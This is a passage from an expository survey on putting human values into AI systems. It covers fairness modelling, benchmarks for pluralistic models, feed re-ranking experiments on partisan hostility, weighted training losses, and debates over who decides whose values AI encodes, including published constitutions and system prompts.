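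Fish and Stark (2021), in *Reflexive Design for Fairness and Other Human Values in Formal Models*, concentrate on the people who build the mathematical model. They take up a criticism by JafariNaimi, Nathan and Hargraves, who say that VSD and similar methods identify a value first and apply it afterwards, as though designers could finish understanding fairness before they start designing. These critics see a value as a hypothesis that designers use to examine a situation and revise as they learn. The criticism applies to a value hierarchy that ethicists fill in once and hand to engineers. It applies less well to the cookie project, whose researchers changed their definition of informed consent after watching people use the browser.

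Fish and Stark ask modellers to pursue four "reflexive" values, which concern the modelling itself:

- Value fidelity means that the model represents the value as people understand it in that setting. An insurer shouldn't borrow a fairness measure from bank lending without checking that it fits, and someone who understands fairness as equal social standing can't settle for a statistical comparison of groups.
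- Accuracy covers the proxies and assumptions as well as the predictions. The insurer would have to ask whether past claims are a good measure of risk.
- Value legibility means that morally important effects appear in the model or that somebody deals with them in another way. If lenders demand life cover, for example, a refused applicant may also lose the chance of a mortgage.
- Value contestation requires modellers to recognise that they take part in a dispute whenever they fix a definition, and to let other people challenge it.

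With these questions, the insurer would probably have found the smelter before the auditor did. But the questions don't show whether the team answered them well, and a hospital or regulator can't compare two products by how carefully their makers reflected. Fish and Stark don't reject formal models, and their questions are perhaps most useful for choosing and criticising metrics.

### Benchmarks for pluralistic models

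In their 2024 roadmap, Sorensen and colleagues also proposed three kinds of benchmark for models that should serve people with different values. The simplest reports several objectives separately. Suppose three hospital assistants get these invented scores out of 100:

| Assistant | Helpfulness | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| P | 90 | 60 |
| Q | 75 | 85 |
| R | 70 | 80 |

Anyone who cares about these two objectives should prefer Q to R, because Q is better at both. The choice between P and Q depends on the weight w that a person gives to helpfulness. P is better when

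90w + 60(1 − w) > 75w + 85(1 − w),

that is, when w is above 0.625. A benchmark that published only the averages (75 for P and 80 for Q) would have made this choice for everyone. Separate scores also revealed that the models in *ContextAdapt* were much better at choosing the right action than at justifying it, which a single average would have hidden. The drawback is that, with ten objectives, one model will seldom beat another on all of them, and buyers will have to choose weights anyway.

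The next kind tests whether one model can make different trade-offs on request. An evaluator asks for several weightings and scores each set of replies by the weighting requested. Kim and colleagues' steering experiments suggest that this would be hard for models, since one strong value tended to crowd out the others. If a benchmark rewards steering in every direction, a model would also lose points for refusing to abandon benevolence, which many people would call a virtue. Someone therefore has to decide which trade-offs a good model may refuse.

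The remaining kind measures agreement with a chosen jury. Agreement can be defined in several ways, which may rank models differently. Suppose 55% of a jury would answer yes to a question and 45% no. One model always outputs yes, while another outputs yes 55% of the time, as a distributional model should.

| Measure | Always says yes | Says yes 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Matches the jury's most common answer | 100% | 55% |
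| Matches a randomly chosen juror | 55% | 50.5% |
| Distance from the jury's spread of answers (0 is best) | 0.45 | 0 |

The second model matches a random juror with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. It reproduces the jury's disagreement exactly but scores worse on the first two measures than a model that ignores almost half the jury. Kim and colleagues' test of value profiles used the measure in the first row, but a developer who wanted to preserve disagreement within a group would need the measure in the last row.

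## Whether a value written into the objective changes the outcome

A benchmark can show that a model ignores almost half a jury, but it doesn't change the model. Designers can do that by writing the value into the objective, which they expect to change the system's behaviour and make people better off. Sceptics expect less because the score used for the value may miss what matters, or people may respond in ways that cancel the benefit. For example, the Wikipedia recruitment tool gave beginners a fair share of invitations but had no measurable effect on whether they stayed.

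Social-media feeds are the best test so far, because researchers have changed how feeds rank posts and then measured what happened to readers' attitudes.

### How a value enters a feed

A typical feed ranks posts by the reactions it predicts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, report that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 used ten kinds of engagement, such as reposting, replying, or lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. In its simplest form, such a score is a weighted sum,

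score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀,

where pₖ is the probability that the reader reacts in way k, and wₖ is the weight the company gives that reaction.

Suppose a company ranks posts by expected points, with 1 point for a like, 2 for a repost and 10 for a reply. A report on a council vote has a 10% chance of a like from a certain reader, 2% of a repost and 1% of a reply, so it scores 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.10 = 0.24. An insult aimed at the other party has chances of 6%, 3% and 4%, so it scores 0.06 + 0.06 + 0.40 = 0.52. The insult ranks higher because people argue with it, and the formula gives an angry reply the same 10 points as a grateful one.

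A value can enter as one more term:

score = w₁p₁ + … + w₁₀p₁₀ − λv.

Here v measures how hostile the post is, say from 0 to 8, and λ is the amount of engagement the company will give up to avoid one point of hostility. If the insult has v = 5 and the report has v = 0, the insult ranks below the report when 0.52 − 5λ < 0.24, which means λ > 0.056.

Researchers outside the companies can't edit this formula, so in the field experiments they used a browser extension to re-order posts the platform had already chosen. Moving every hostile post to the bottom is like setting λ very high, so these experiments provide little evidence about the moderate values of λ that a company would be more likely to accept.

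### What engagement ranking selects

Over two weeks in February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. Comparing the two sets separates the algorithm's effect from that of users' own choice of whom to follow.

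The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent tweets (by 0.47 standard deviations of the recent tweets' ratings) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling worse about those opponents (0.17). Users liked the algorithm's choices slightly better overall (0.06) but liked its political tweets less than the recent ones (−0.18). Engagement was therefore a poor proxy for what people said they wanted to see, at least for political tweets.

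One remedy is to rank by what people say they want. Milli and colleagues simulated this by picking, from each user's twenty or so tweets, the ten that the user most wanted to see more of. The simulated feed was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. The share of tweets attacking the reader's opponents stayed about the same, which would have disappointed someone who wanted less hostility between the parties. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favor of the less hostile ones, hostile content fell sharply and users did not see more from their own side.

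The simulation had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them selected for engagement. With more tweets to choose from, a platform could probably find civil ones from the other party that users would welcome. The audit also recorded reactions to single tweets, and those reactions may not last.

### From a survey scale to a score for posts

To reduce hostility directly, a designer has to define it well enough for a computer to score. Jia, Lam and colleagues (*Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, 2023) borrowed a definition from an earlier political science study of 32,059 people. That study measured "anti-democratic attitudes" by eight variables, including dislike of the other party, support for partisan violence, distrust of people in general, and willingness to reject lost elections. Jia and colleagues turned each variable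 into instructions for rating how strongly a post would promote that attitude, from 1 to 3, so a post's total runs from 8 to 24. They call an objective built this way a "societal objective function".

Two researchers rated 405 political Facebook posts by hand, and their ratings agreed closely. In March 2023, 1,380 Americans who favoured one of the two main parties took part in an experiment. Most read a mock feed of 60 of the posts, which took about seven minutes on average, while a control group saw no feed. Everyone then rated how warmly they felt towards the other party, from 0 to 100. The table shows how much each group's animosity (the warmth rating reversed) differed from that of people whose feed ranked posts by engagement.

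| What people saw | Animosity compared with the engagement feed |
|---|---|
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | 5.0 points lower |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | 4.5 points lower |
| Anti-democratic posts behind a warning | 3.2 points lower (not statistically significant) |
| Newest posts first | 4.8 points lower |
| No feed at all | 8.1 points lower |

Re-ranking the feed to put anti-democratic posts at the bottom worked about as well as sorting by date, which needs no definition of democracy. People who read nothing had the lowest average, though the difference from the re-ranked feed could be due to chance. The experiment gives better evidence that engagement ranking does harm than that the value term does good. The term may have another advantage over date order, because a platform could combine it with engagement and still show people posts that interest them. People spent no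 less time on the re-ranked feed than on the engagement feed.

Jia and colleagues then gave the same rating instructions to the language model GPT-4. Its total scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the human scores. In a second experiment with 558 people, ranking by GPT-4's scores reduced animosity by 0.25 standard deviations compared with engagement ranking, close to the 0.27 reduction from ranking by the human scores.

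The total obscures GPT-4's failure on an important variable, support for undemocratic practices, where it agreed with the human ratings slightly less than chance would predict. This was partly because 99% of the posts used for this test showed no such support. The score therefore mostly reflected the more common variables, such as dislike of the other party, and has better construct validity as a measure of partisan hostility than of commitment to democracy. Similarly, none of the feeds in the first experiment changed readers' support for undemocratic practices, such as closing polling stations in the other party's areas.

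### A week of re-ranked posts on X

A mock feed made up entirely of politics is a strong experimental treatment. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, tested the idea on people's own feeds on X (formerly Twitter). *Science* published the experiment in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*.

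A browser extension sent each participant's feed to a server, where a language model flagged political posts that expressed at least four of the eight attitudes. Such posts made up 10.6% of what people saw. The extension left feeds unchanged for three days. For the next seven, it either moved flagged posts far down the feed or added a few more at random positions. Each version had its own control group. In all, 1,256 people completed the study in the summer of 2024, during the presidential campaign.

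People who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on the 100-degree scale (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees cooler (0.17 to 4.79). Both changes were in the expected direction, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although each interval comes close to zero. Anger and sadness while reading also fell in the first group and rose in the second, but the researchers found no difference in emotions the day after the experiment ended. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect from the extension, so few can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Jia, who worked on this study too, told Northeastern University that the team chose not to remove any posts because of possible concerns about censorship.

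Piccardi and colleagues compare the two-degree change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties. The comparison makes the change sound large, but nobody knows whether it would last, because the final survey came one day after the experiment ended.

They also found no statistically significant loss of engagement, which they take as a sign that platforms could adopt the method with little downside. However, people who saw fewer flagged posts reposted 0.46% of posts, compared with 0.74% in the control group, and liked 4.15%, compared with 4.96%. These differences may be noise, but a company would want a larger study before it risked losing more than a third of its reposts.

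### Five algorithms over six months

Sceptics can point to several large experiments that found no effect on polarization. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) summarises a series run on Facebook and Instagram with their owner, Meta, in which sorting posts by date, reducing reshares and demoting sources that shared the reader's politics all left polarization unchanged. A later study switched people between algorithmic and chronological feeds and also found no change in affective polarization, meaning dislike of the other party relative to one's own.

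These results count against the idea that ending engagement ranking would cure polarization, and they suggest that the benefit of chronological order in Jia's mock feed was short-lived. They are weaker evidence against adding a value term to the objective, because a chronological feed still shows any insults a reader's friends have just posted, whereas the experiment on X targeted the insults.

Stray and colleagues ran the longest and largest test of value terms described here. They assigned 9,386 people to their usual feeds or to one of five algorithms on Facebook, Reddit and X, from September 2024 to February 2025. Expert judges chose three of the algorithms in a competition. One promoted "bridging" posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and another did the same and also demoted insults and outrage. A third added posts that challenged stereotypes of the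 parties, and a fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources across the political spectrum.

Taken together, the algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move a typical person from the 50th percentile to the 49th. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other party shrank by about 1.5 degrees. Two algorithms had a statistically significant effect on polarization individually: one promoted bridging posts and demoted hostile ones, and the other added news.

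| | Feed | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Mock feed of political posts | About 7 minutes | 5.0 points less animosity than with engagement ranking |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Own feed on X, with fewer hostile posts | 7 days | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Own feeds on three platforms | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

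The table does not show that the effect fades with time, because the mock feed contained much more politics than real feeds do, and Stray and colleagues measured a gap, which can also shrink because people like their own party less. They think six months was long enough for participants' behaviour to settle, so the small effect should continue for as long as the algorithm is used.

The algorithms seem to have done little else to make society healthier. Stray and colleagues found no change in well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences on the platforms. They spent 0.32 more minutes a day on X but 0.37 fewer on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, so the subtitle's claim of less polarization "without Sacrificing Engagement" holds only for X. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension,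 9,386 met the conditions for the analysis, and the last survey received only 3,739 responses, though those who left did not differ significantly from those who stayed.

### Values that users choose

Researchers chose the value in all of these experiments, but other projects let users choose. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) uses Schwartz's theory of basic values, because a complete system makes the tensions between values explicit. Users state how much each value matters to them in general, and the algorithm re-orders their feed to match. This assumes that people want the same things from a feed as from the rest of life, though someone who puts tradition first at home may open X to read jokes.

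*Alexandria* (2025) lets users turn 78 values up or down while they read X. In a study of 257 people, those with access to all 78 used about half of them on average, so a single slider for "quality" would probably not have satisfied them. They commonly turned up cheerfulness, quality of content and imagination. Only 23 of the 78 values had an average weight clearly different from zero. For the other 55, some people may have turned up what others turned down, in which case a single feed based on the average weights would ignore their disagreement.

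These figures show that people will use such controls, but not that the resulting feed makes them happier or better informed. That is worth checking because, in Milli's simulation, users who got more of what they wanted also saw less from their political opponents.

### Why a weighted loss can backfire

In all of these experiments, the models that predict reactions stayed the same, and the software applied the value afterwards, when it ordered the posts. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) shows that building the value into training instead can give worse results, even by the designer's own measure.

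Their main example is a neural network that looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays. Suppose a missed case is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. The usual approach, weighted training, makes the loss for errors on pneumonia images 99 times as heavy as for other images. The alternative is to train with the ordinary loss, so that the model learns an accurate probability q, and to apply the weights later. With only two possible diagnoses, the later adjustment replaces q with

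p = 99q / (99q + 1 − q).

The system then reports pneumonia when p is above 0.5, which happens when q is above 1%. The hiring formula would give the same cut-off. If the model could learn the probabilities perfectly, both methods would lead to the same decisions.

Real models learn imperfectly, and the loss affects what they learn. Autor and colleagues distinguish between choosing an answer based on what a model has already learned and learning enough to choose well. Weights in the loss push the choice in the right direction, but they can reduce the reward for learning. With weights of 99 to 1, a patient with a 50% chance of pneumonia gets an output of 0.99, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.999. These outputs are so close that learning to tell the two patients apart brings little benefit.

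The size of this effect depends on the patients. If half the patients have a 10% chance of pneumonia and half a 90% chance, and the model cannot yet tell them apart, learning to do so would cut the ordinary loss by 53% but the weighted loss by only 31%. If the chances were instead 0.1% and 5%, on either side of the cut-off, learning to tell the patients apart would cut the ordinary loss by 13% and the weighted loss by 29%. Weighting would then increase the reward for learning a distinction that matters to the decision. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighting can strengthen the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Since only 0.3% of their training images showed pneumonia, the theory alone is not enough to determine which method should perform better, and the experiment is the more important evidence.

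Each model was trained five times with each method. The table shows how much better the models did, on average, when the weights were applied after training. The value of the decisions was measured by counting correct answers, with those in the emphasised class counting 99 times as much.

| Class with extra weight | Reduction in weighted loss | Gain in the value of decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 7.0% | 5.8% |
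| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration in the lungs | 1.4% | 0% |
| Cats, in a set of everyday images | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, in a larger set | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Applying the weights afterwards always reduced the weighted loss, which is the quantity that weighted training is meant to minimise. The decisions improved less, because a better probability changes a decision only when it crosses the cut-off. For two of the lung and heart conditions, they didn't improve at all. Using no weights at all, either in training or afterwards, gave a higher weighted loss than training with them.

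An employer who cares more about wrongful rejections than wrongful acceptances would probably do best to train for accurate probabilities and then lower the cut-off. This works because the model has already learned to estimate how likely a wrongful rejection is. If a forum's model has never learned to read a minority dialect, no later adjustment can make up for that. Giving the dialect speakers' comments more weight in training might help, but Autor and colleagues didn't test weights for groups of people. They also didn't cover systems that act in several steps or situations where the data change after training.

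### What the evidence leaves open

The feed experiments support including one value, less hostility between political parties, as a term in ranking. Demoting hostile posts makes Americans feel slightly better about the other party, and the longest experiment suggests that this effect can last for several months while the re-ranking continues. Nobody has shown that it makes them more committed to democratic rules. Jia and colleagues propose the same method for mental health, diversity and environmental sustainability, but a post can be bad for someone's mental health without any sign of it in the text, and a classifier that reads only the post would miss that.

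Experiments that use a browser extension can't show how the people who write the posts would respond. If X itself demoted partisan insults, posters might write fewer of them, and Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect for this reason. Posters might also learn to express contempt in ways the classifier misses, as sceptics would predict, and Jia and colleagues warn that people could write text to mislead such models. The two field experiments covered only American users on desktop computers around one presidential election. Only a platform could answer most of these questions, by adding the value term to its own ranking formula, testing several settings of λ, and including its mobile apps.

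## Who may decide whose values count

If X demoted partisan insults, as the feed experiments did, its engineers would be setting a rule for millions of readers and writers who had never agreed to it. Publishing the rule and saying whose values it serves would let critics know what to object to, but it would not show that the company had the right to choose. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) gives an example from Phoenix, where Waymo ran its self-driving cars. Residents complained that "they didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test," even though Waymo regularly published safety reports.

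Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, ask which values designers should encode in AI and "who has the right to make these decisions" when people disagree about what is valuable. Proposed answers include designers who respect universal moral values, the affected communities, and the public through a fair procedure. Some people deny that values reside in software at all, which would mean that no designer can put them there.

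### Universal values and the researcher's voice

Friedman and Hendry hold that some values are universal, although cultures put them into practice differently. This view gives a designer grounds to refuse a job. In a society that accepted slavery, for example, a designer could decline to build a system for tracking runaways, whatever slave-owners said in a survey. The view also protects people who were outvoted or never consulted.

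In 2012 Alan Borning, who had helped to develop VSD, and Michael Muller argued that VSD researchers should moderate their claim about universal values and explain which culture and period their lists of values came from. Johnson and Verdicchio (2024), in *The sociotechnical entanglement of AI and values*, agree that values need interpreting and that the interpretations change. For example, some companies take privacy to mean a long policy that customers accept by default, while activists consider such policies a sham, though both would say that they value privacy.

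Borning and Muller also asked VSD researchers to include more of the participants' own voices in publications, and to make the researchers' own voice easier to recognise. A researcher who writes that participants "valued autonomy" may have translated a dozen different complaints into one academic word. Participants can't correct that translation for readers who never see what they said.

Researchers in the field have since listed power and cultural sensitivity among the themes for future work. Supporters of universal values can also fall back on a narrower claim, that a few values set limits everywhere and people should settle the rest locally. This position seems better. A ban on helping slave-owners needs little interpretation and answers the worry about unjust local norms, whereas a universal value of privacy is too vague to settle how long an engineer should keep a patient's records.

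### Participation without power

The people affected by a system have an obvious claim to a say in it, but inviting them to a workshop doesn't give them any authority. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Mona Sloane and colleagues warned of "participation-washing". They pointed out that people often take part in machine learning only by doing work for it, such as labelling images, sometimes without knowing that they are contributing. Others give their opinions in a consultation and never learn what was done with those opinions. Sloane and colleagues contrasted both with lasting partnerships in which a community shares power.

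*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023), by Fernando Delgado and colleagues, examines self-described participatory AI projects. Most of these projects consulted people on limited aspects of a design, and few let them make the important decisions.

The food charity's algorithm partly meets this standard. Participants decided how to divide the votes, which is more than most consultations offer, but employees kept the final choice and the people who ate the food had no vote. On Wikipedia, organisers had real power over one feature because they could veto fully automatic invitations.

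Consultation can still be worthwhile when it transfers no power. A designer who learns that a mother can't get her child up a hill to school may fix the problem without giving her a vote. The objection is strongest when a company uses the consultation to claim that the public approved its product. It can make that claim honestly only if people could have said no. Dobbe and colleagues apply this to the start of a project, arguing that not building the system should remain an option if stakeholders still object after discussing the design.

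### A procedure that everyone could accept

A local charity can invite most of the groups it affects to a workshop, but a chatbot company can't do that with all its users, let alone everyone those users write about. Gabriel and Ghazavi observe that most technical work on alignment deals with one person and one machine, and call for methods that include many people's perspectives.

Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) suggests looking for principles that people can accept despite their different moral beliefs, without first finding the true moral theory. People from many traditions might already agree on a core of human rights. They might also choose principles behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position in society they will occupy, or vote on them.

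The veil of ignorance works well for some choices. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the manager or the employee with epilepsy would probably want an office assistant that keeps diagnoses confidential. The veil helps less with the choice between a secular and a religious reply to a grieving user, since someone who forgot her own faith still wouldn't know which reply is better.

LaCroix takes the word "principal" from economics, where it means someone who delegates a task to an agent, such as an employer who hires a manager. An AI system has many principals, and LaCroix argues that the values they share become fewer as their number grows. Suppose each person has a 99% chance of accepting a certain principle, independently of everyone else. The chance that all of them accept it is

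0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 for 100 people, and 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00004 for 1,000 people.

The millions of people who use a product cannot be expected to all agree on any principles except ones like "be fair", which are too vague for an engineer to optimise.

A fair procedure doesn't need unanimity, because people can accept a decision they voted against. LaCroix agrees that such a procedure can reduce conflict over who has authority but thinks misalignment can persist for other reasons. The objective may be a poor proxy for what people agreed on, and they may be unable to check what the system does. In any real institution, people with more expertise and power will also have more influence over the result. San Francisco's school board needed to find out that segregation had increased under its assignment system, and to be able to change course. LaCroix's objections are therefore best read as a case for adding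 audits and rights of appeal to a fair procedure.

LaCroix expects disagreement to become harder to manage as systems become more general and reach more people. AlphaFold has a narrow task, predicting the structures of proteins, and few people would want it done differently. A general chatbot, by contrast, answers questions about religion, medicine and politics in dozens of countries. This is a claim about how the sources of misalignment interact, and LaCroix doesn't test it.

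LaCroix's distinction between "shareholders" and "stakeholders" obscures differences in control among the shareholders. Shareholders are everyone involved in making, using or profiting from a system, including the company, its regulators and its customers, while stakeholders are the people the system affects. LaCroix recognises that the groups overlap. But a customer who pays $20 a month for a chatbot has far less control over it than the company does, and may have more in common with the people the chatbot writes about.

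### Values that nobody wrote into the code

All these answers depend on the assumption that someone with the authority could put the right values into a system. Johnson and Verdicchio reject it. They argue that code is a series of instructions to a machine, and that people attribute values to a system because of what happens when the code runs among people with their own habits and interests.

One study examined a social network's handling of an advertisement for jobs in science and engineering. The wording was gender-neutral, but the network showed the advertisement to fewer women than men. The network auctioned each advertising space on a page, taking into account each advertiser's bid and the likelihood of a click. Companies selling consumer goods were especially keen to reach young women, so showing them any advertisement cost more.

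Suppose the employer bids €0.60 for every reader, while a shop bids €0.80 for women and €0.40 for men, and everyone is equally likely to click. The employer wins every auction for a man and none for a woman. Neither advertiser intended to keep women out of engineering, and the software contains no rule against women.

The shops' budgets and the network's business model also produced the result, which is a good reason not to leave the decision to programmers. That doesn't make the programmers powerless. The network could hold separate auctions for job advertisements, which would take a few code changes and a willingness to lose some revenue. Johnson and Verdicchio accept that redesign can help if it involves more than recoding. Their view would do harm if a company used it to spread the blame over so many people that nobody had to act.

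Johnson and Verdicchio also criticise van de Poel's idea that a system can embody a value, using the example of Iron Dome, Israel's missile-interception system. Its designers intended it to defend Israeli lives. Johnson and Verdicchio ask whether the software would stop embodying that value if Hamas found a tactic that got missiles through, even though nobody had changed the code. They also point out that other people see the system as a tool of hegemony. Van de Poel could answer that a sea dike still embodies safety after an exceptional storm has flooded the land behind it, because he judges a design by its proper use under the conditions it was built for. That answers the question about the tactic but doesn't settle which description of Iron Dome is right, and the two sides would be unlikely to let its engineers decide.

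### Choices that no formula settles

Two organisations can support the same value and still disagree about where to set a threshold. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition software, to search for members of Congress in a collection of public arrest photographs. The software wrongly matched 28 members, and Dobbe and colleagues report that about 40% of these were people of colour. The ACLU concluded that the software was unsafe for police work. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold too low for such a serious task, and that nobody outside the ACLU knew how it had assembled the photographs.

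Amazon let its customers set the threshold with a slider and advised them on where to set it. Dobbe and colleagues think the dispute is about more than where the threshold is set. Amazon had worked out what counted as safe with the software's buyers. The ACLU was speaking for people whom the police might stop because of a false match, who had no contract with Amazon and had not agreed to anything.

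Dobbe and colleagues think that no formal objective can settle such choices, and they draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's account of "hard choices", in which two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they aren't equally good. Suppose a city is choosing between a strict threshold S, which misses more suspects, and a lenient threshold L, which leads to more wrongful stops, and can't say that either is better. An objective u gives each option a number, so if neither is better, then u(S) = u(L). If a slightly improved strict threshold, S⁺, prevents one more wrongful stop a year, then u(S⁺) > u(S) = u(L), and the city ought to choose S⁺ without hesitation. Most people would find the choice between S⁺ and L as hard as before, which suggests that S and L weren't equal.

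Someone who believes that every pair of options has a true ranking would say that the city doesn't know its own priorities well enough, and that more questions would reveal them. On either view, somebody has to pick a threshold for the software, as with the employer's cut-off for job applicants. If Chang is right, the city partly creates its priorities by choosing, which makes it more important that the people affected take part.

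Dobbe and colleagues want people to have ways to dissent at every stage of a system's design, training and use. During design, stakeholders can rule out certain uses or the whole system. During training, the team has to agree on how to divide its effort between testing for its customers' purposes and looking for hidden harms. Once the system is in use, people need "exit", the ability to leave, and "voice", a channel for proposals that the company has to consider.

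Customers can exit by cancelling a subscription, but that option isn't open to a passer-by whose face the police compare with arrest photographs. Dobbe and colleagues therefore suggest that Amazon could give vulnerable groups a way to opt out, though the software would have to recognise people in order to exclude them. Voice is probably more useful than exit for protecting indirect stakeholders. Dobbe and colleagues apply their scheme to Rekognition only in retrospect, so they can't show that it would have produced a better threshold or prevented the dispute.

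### What the developers publish

Two companies have published long statements of how their chatbots should behave and have asked members of the public about them. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans which rules a chatbot should follow. Participants could propose rules and vote on one another's. The researchers turned the proposals with broad support into a "public constitution", which overlapped with Anthropic's own principles by about half. They then trained one small model on each set of principles. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias in tests than the other and did about as well in language and mathematics.

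The experiment showed that a company can train a model on principles that the public helped to write. It had less effect on the product. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had taken one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights. The method also kept proposals that people broadly agreed on and dropped those that divided them, though authority matters most on contested questions. The participants were a thousand Americans, who can't speak for users in India or Brazil.

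In January 2026, Anthropic published a new constitution for its general Claude models. Its staff wrote the document with comments from outside experts and earlier versions of Claude. Under the constitution, Claude should give weight to instructions from its "principals", which are Anthropic, the businesses that build products on Claude, and users. In LaCroix's terms, all three are shareholders. Claude should also consider other people's interests, but those people can't give it instructions.

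OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which sets out a "chain of command" in which neither developers nor users can override the company's most basic rules. In 2025 OpenAI asked over 1,000 people in several countries to rank possible replies to contentious requests, then compared their rankings with what the Model Spec implied. The two mostly agreed. Where they differed, OpenAI changed some passages and left others unchanged. This is consultation in Delgado's sense, since the company chose the requests and decided which disagreements to act on. It is still more than most developers do, and readers can compare the old and new texts.

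Publication is also limited because a company can change a chatbot's behaviour without changing its published principles. Chatbots also follow a system prompt, standing instructions that the company places before the user's messages. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) describes how quickly these prompts can change. Within one week in July 2025, xAI deleted a line that encouraged its chatbot Grok to make well-supported but "politically incorrect" claims, added a similar line three days later, and then told Grok not to base its answers on the stated beliefs of xAI or its owner, Elon Musk. Within months, Anthropic's prompts for Claude went from allowing some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to forbidding graphic examples.

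Outsiders know about these changes because both companies publish prompts. Most companies keep theirs secret, and some tell the chatbot to refuse requests to see them. One reason for secrecy is that people can use a prompt to look for ways around its safety rules. Of the 1,309 system prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected, only 32 came from official sources. The rest came from public collections, which included leaked prompts and many written for small custom chatbots. Neumann and colleagues add that companies rarely report systematic tests of what their prompts do.

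### What users want to know and change

Neumann and colleagues also surveyed 109 chatbot users. Only 12% hadn't suspected that system prompts existed. After seeing real examples, 89% wanted some transparency about system prompts and 79% wanted some control over them.

| What participants wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| To see the full system prompt | 27% |
| To see a summary | 23% |
| To set their own preferences | 20% |
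| To choose from preset options | 15% |
| To have the system adapt automatically | 14% |
| To edit the prompt without restriction | 8% |

The figures don't support either a fully secret prompt or one that every user can rewrite. 73% of participants also thought that publishing prompts posed a real security risk. The percentages for the full text and a summary were similar, but the choice between them matters because an outsider can check a full prompt for a line that favours the company, while a company that wrote such a line could leave it out of a summary.

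Over half the participants chose each of four values that should guide system prompts: privacy, freedom from bias, human welfare and accountability. They chose from a list of thirteen that the researchers had taken from the VSD literature. Borning and Muller's criticism of such lists applies here, because participants could raise a value missing from the list only in written comments. Participants thought system prompts could reduce bias but worried that companies could also use them to introduce it, and one wrote that technologists' values come from "a few urban centers".

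The survey is small, and 44% of the participants used AI daily. Participants reported what they would like, but not what they would give up to have it. The survey covers only users, which is its greatest limitation for the question of authority. Someone whose messages an assistant reads, or whose job application it ranks, might want a say in the system prompt but would care much less about choosing the assistant's tone.

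### Keeping the dispute open

Since any settlement will leave some people dissatisfied, a designer could try to make the values easy to challenge later. In *Infrastructuring Contestability*, Mayer (2025) proposes a system in which communities write "value profiles", machine-readable files that set out their values, rights and duties. A profile for fair commerce might require that cancelling a subscription take no more steps than signing up. Users decide which profiles apply in each situation, for instance one for scientific discussion in their news feed and a family-friendly one in a group chat. Members who dislike a change to their community's profile can copy it and start their own version, as programmers do with open-source software.

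All profiles must respect "meta-rules" based on human rights, law and widely accepted norms such as the protection of minors. When two profiles conflict, the software resolves the conflict by a published method and notifies the user. This approach is close to the compromise on universal values because it sets a few fixed limits and allows differences within them.

Mayer would also require public bodies to publish profiles. A police force that uses software to direct its patrols would have to state its priorities as numbers, for example a weight of 10 for violent crime and 1 for minor infractions. Residents could then argue about the weights, and the city could test rival products against them before buying one.

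Published weights can still mislead residents. Suppose one district records 2 violent crimes and 50 minor infractions, and another records 4 violent crimes and 5 infractions. With Mayer's weights of 10 for a violent crime and 1 for an infraction, the first district scores 2 × 10 + 50 = 70 and the second 4 × 10 + 5 = 45. The patrols go to the district with half as many recorded violent crimes, although a reader of the profile would think that violent crime came first. The weight on violent crime would have to exceed 22.5 to reverse the order. LaCroix points out that arrest records measure police activity better than they measure crime. If the extra patrols record more infractions, the first district's score will rise further. Residents would therefore need to see the data and the resulting patrols as well as the weights.

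The proposal leaves fewer decisions to the centre, but somebody still has to write the meta-rules and the method for resolving conflicts. Mayer says only that broad democratic processes should make the meta-rules legitimate. Mayer also warns that communities could harden into separate camps, large groups could dominate small ones, hostile groups could write manipulative profiles, and ordinary users could find it too much work to manage several profiles.

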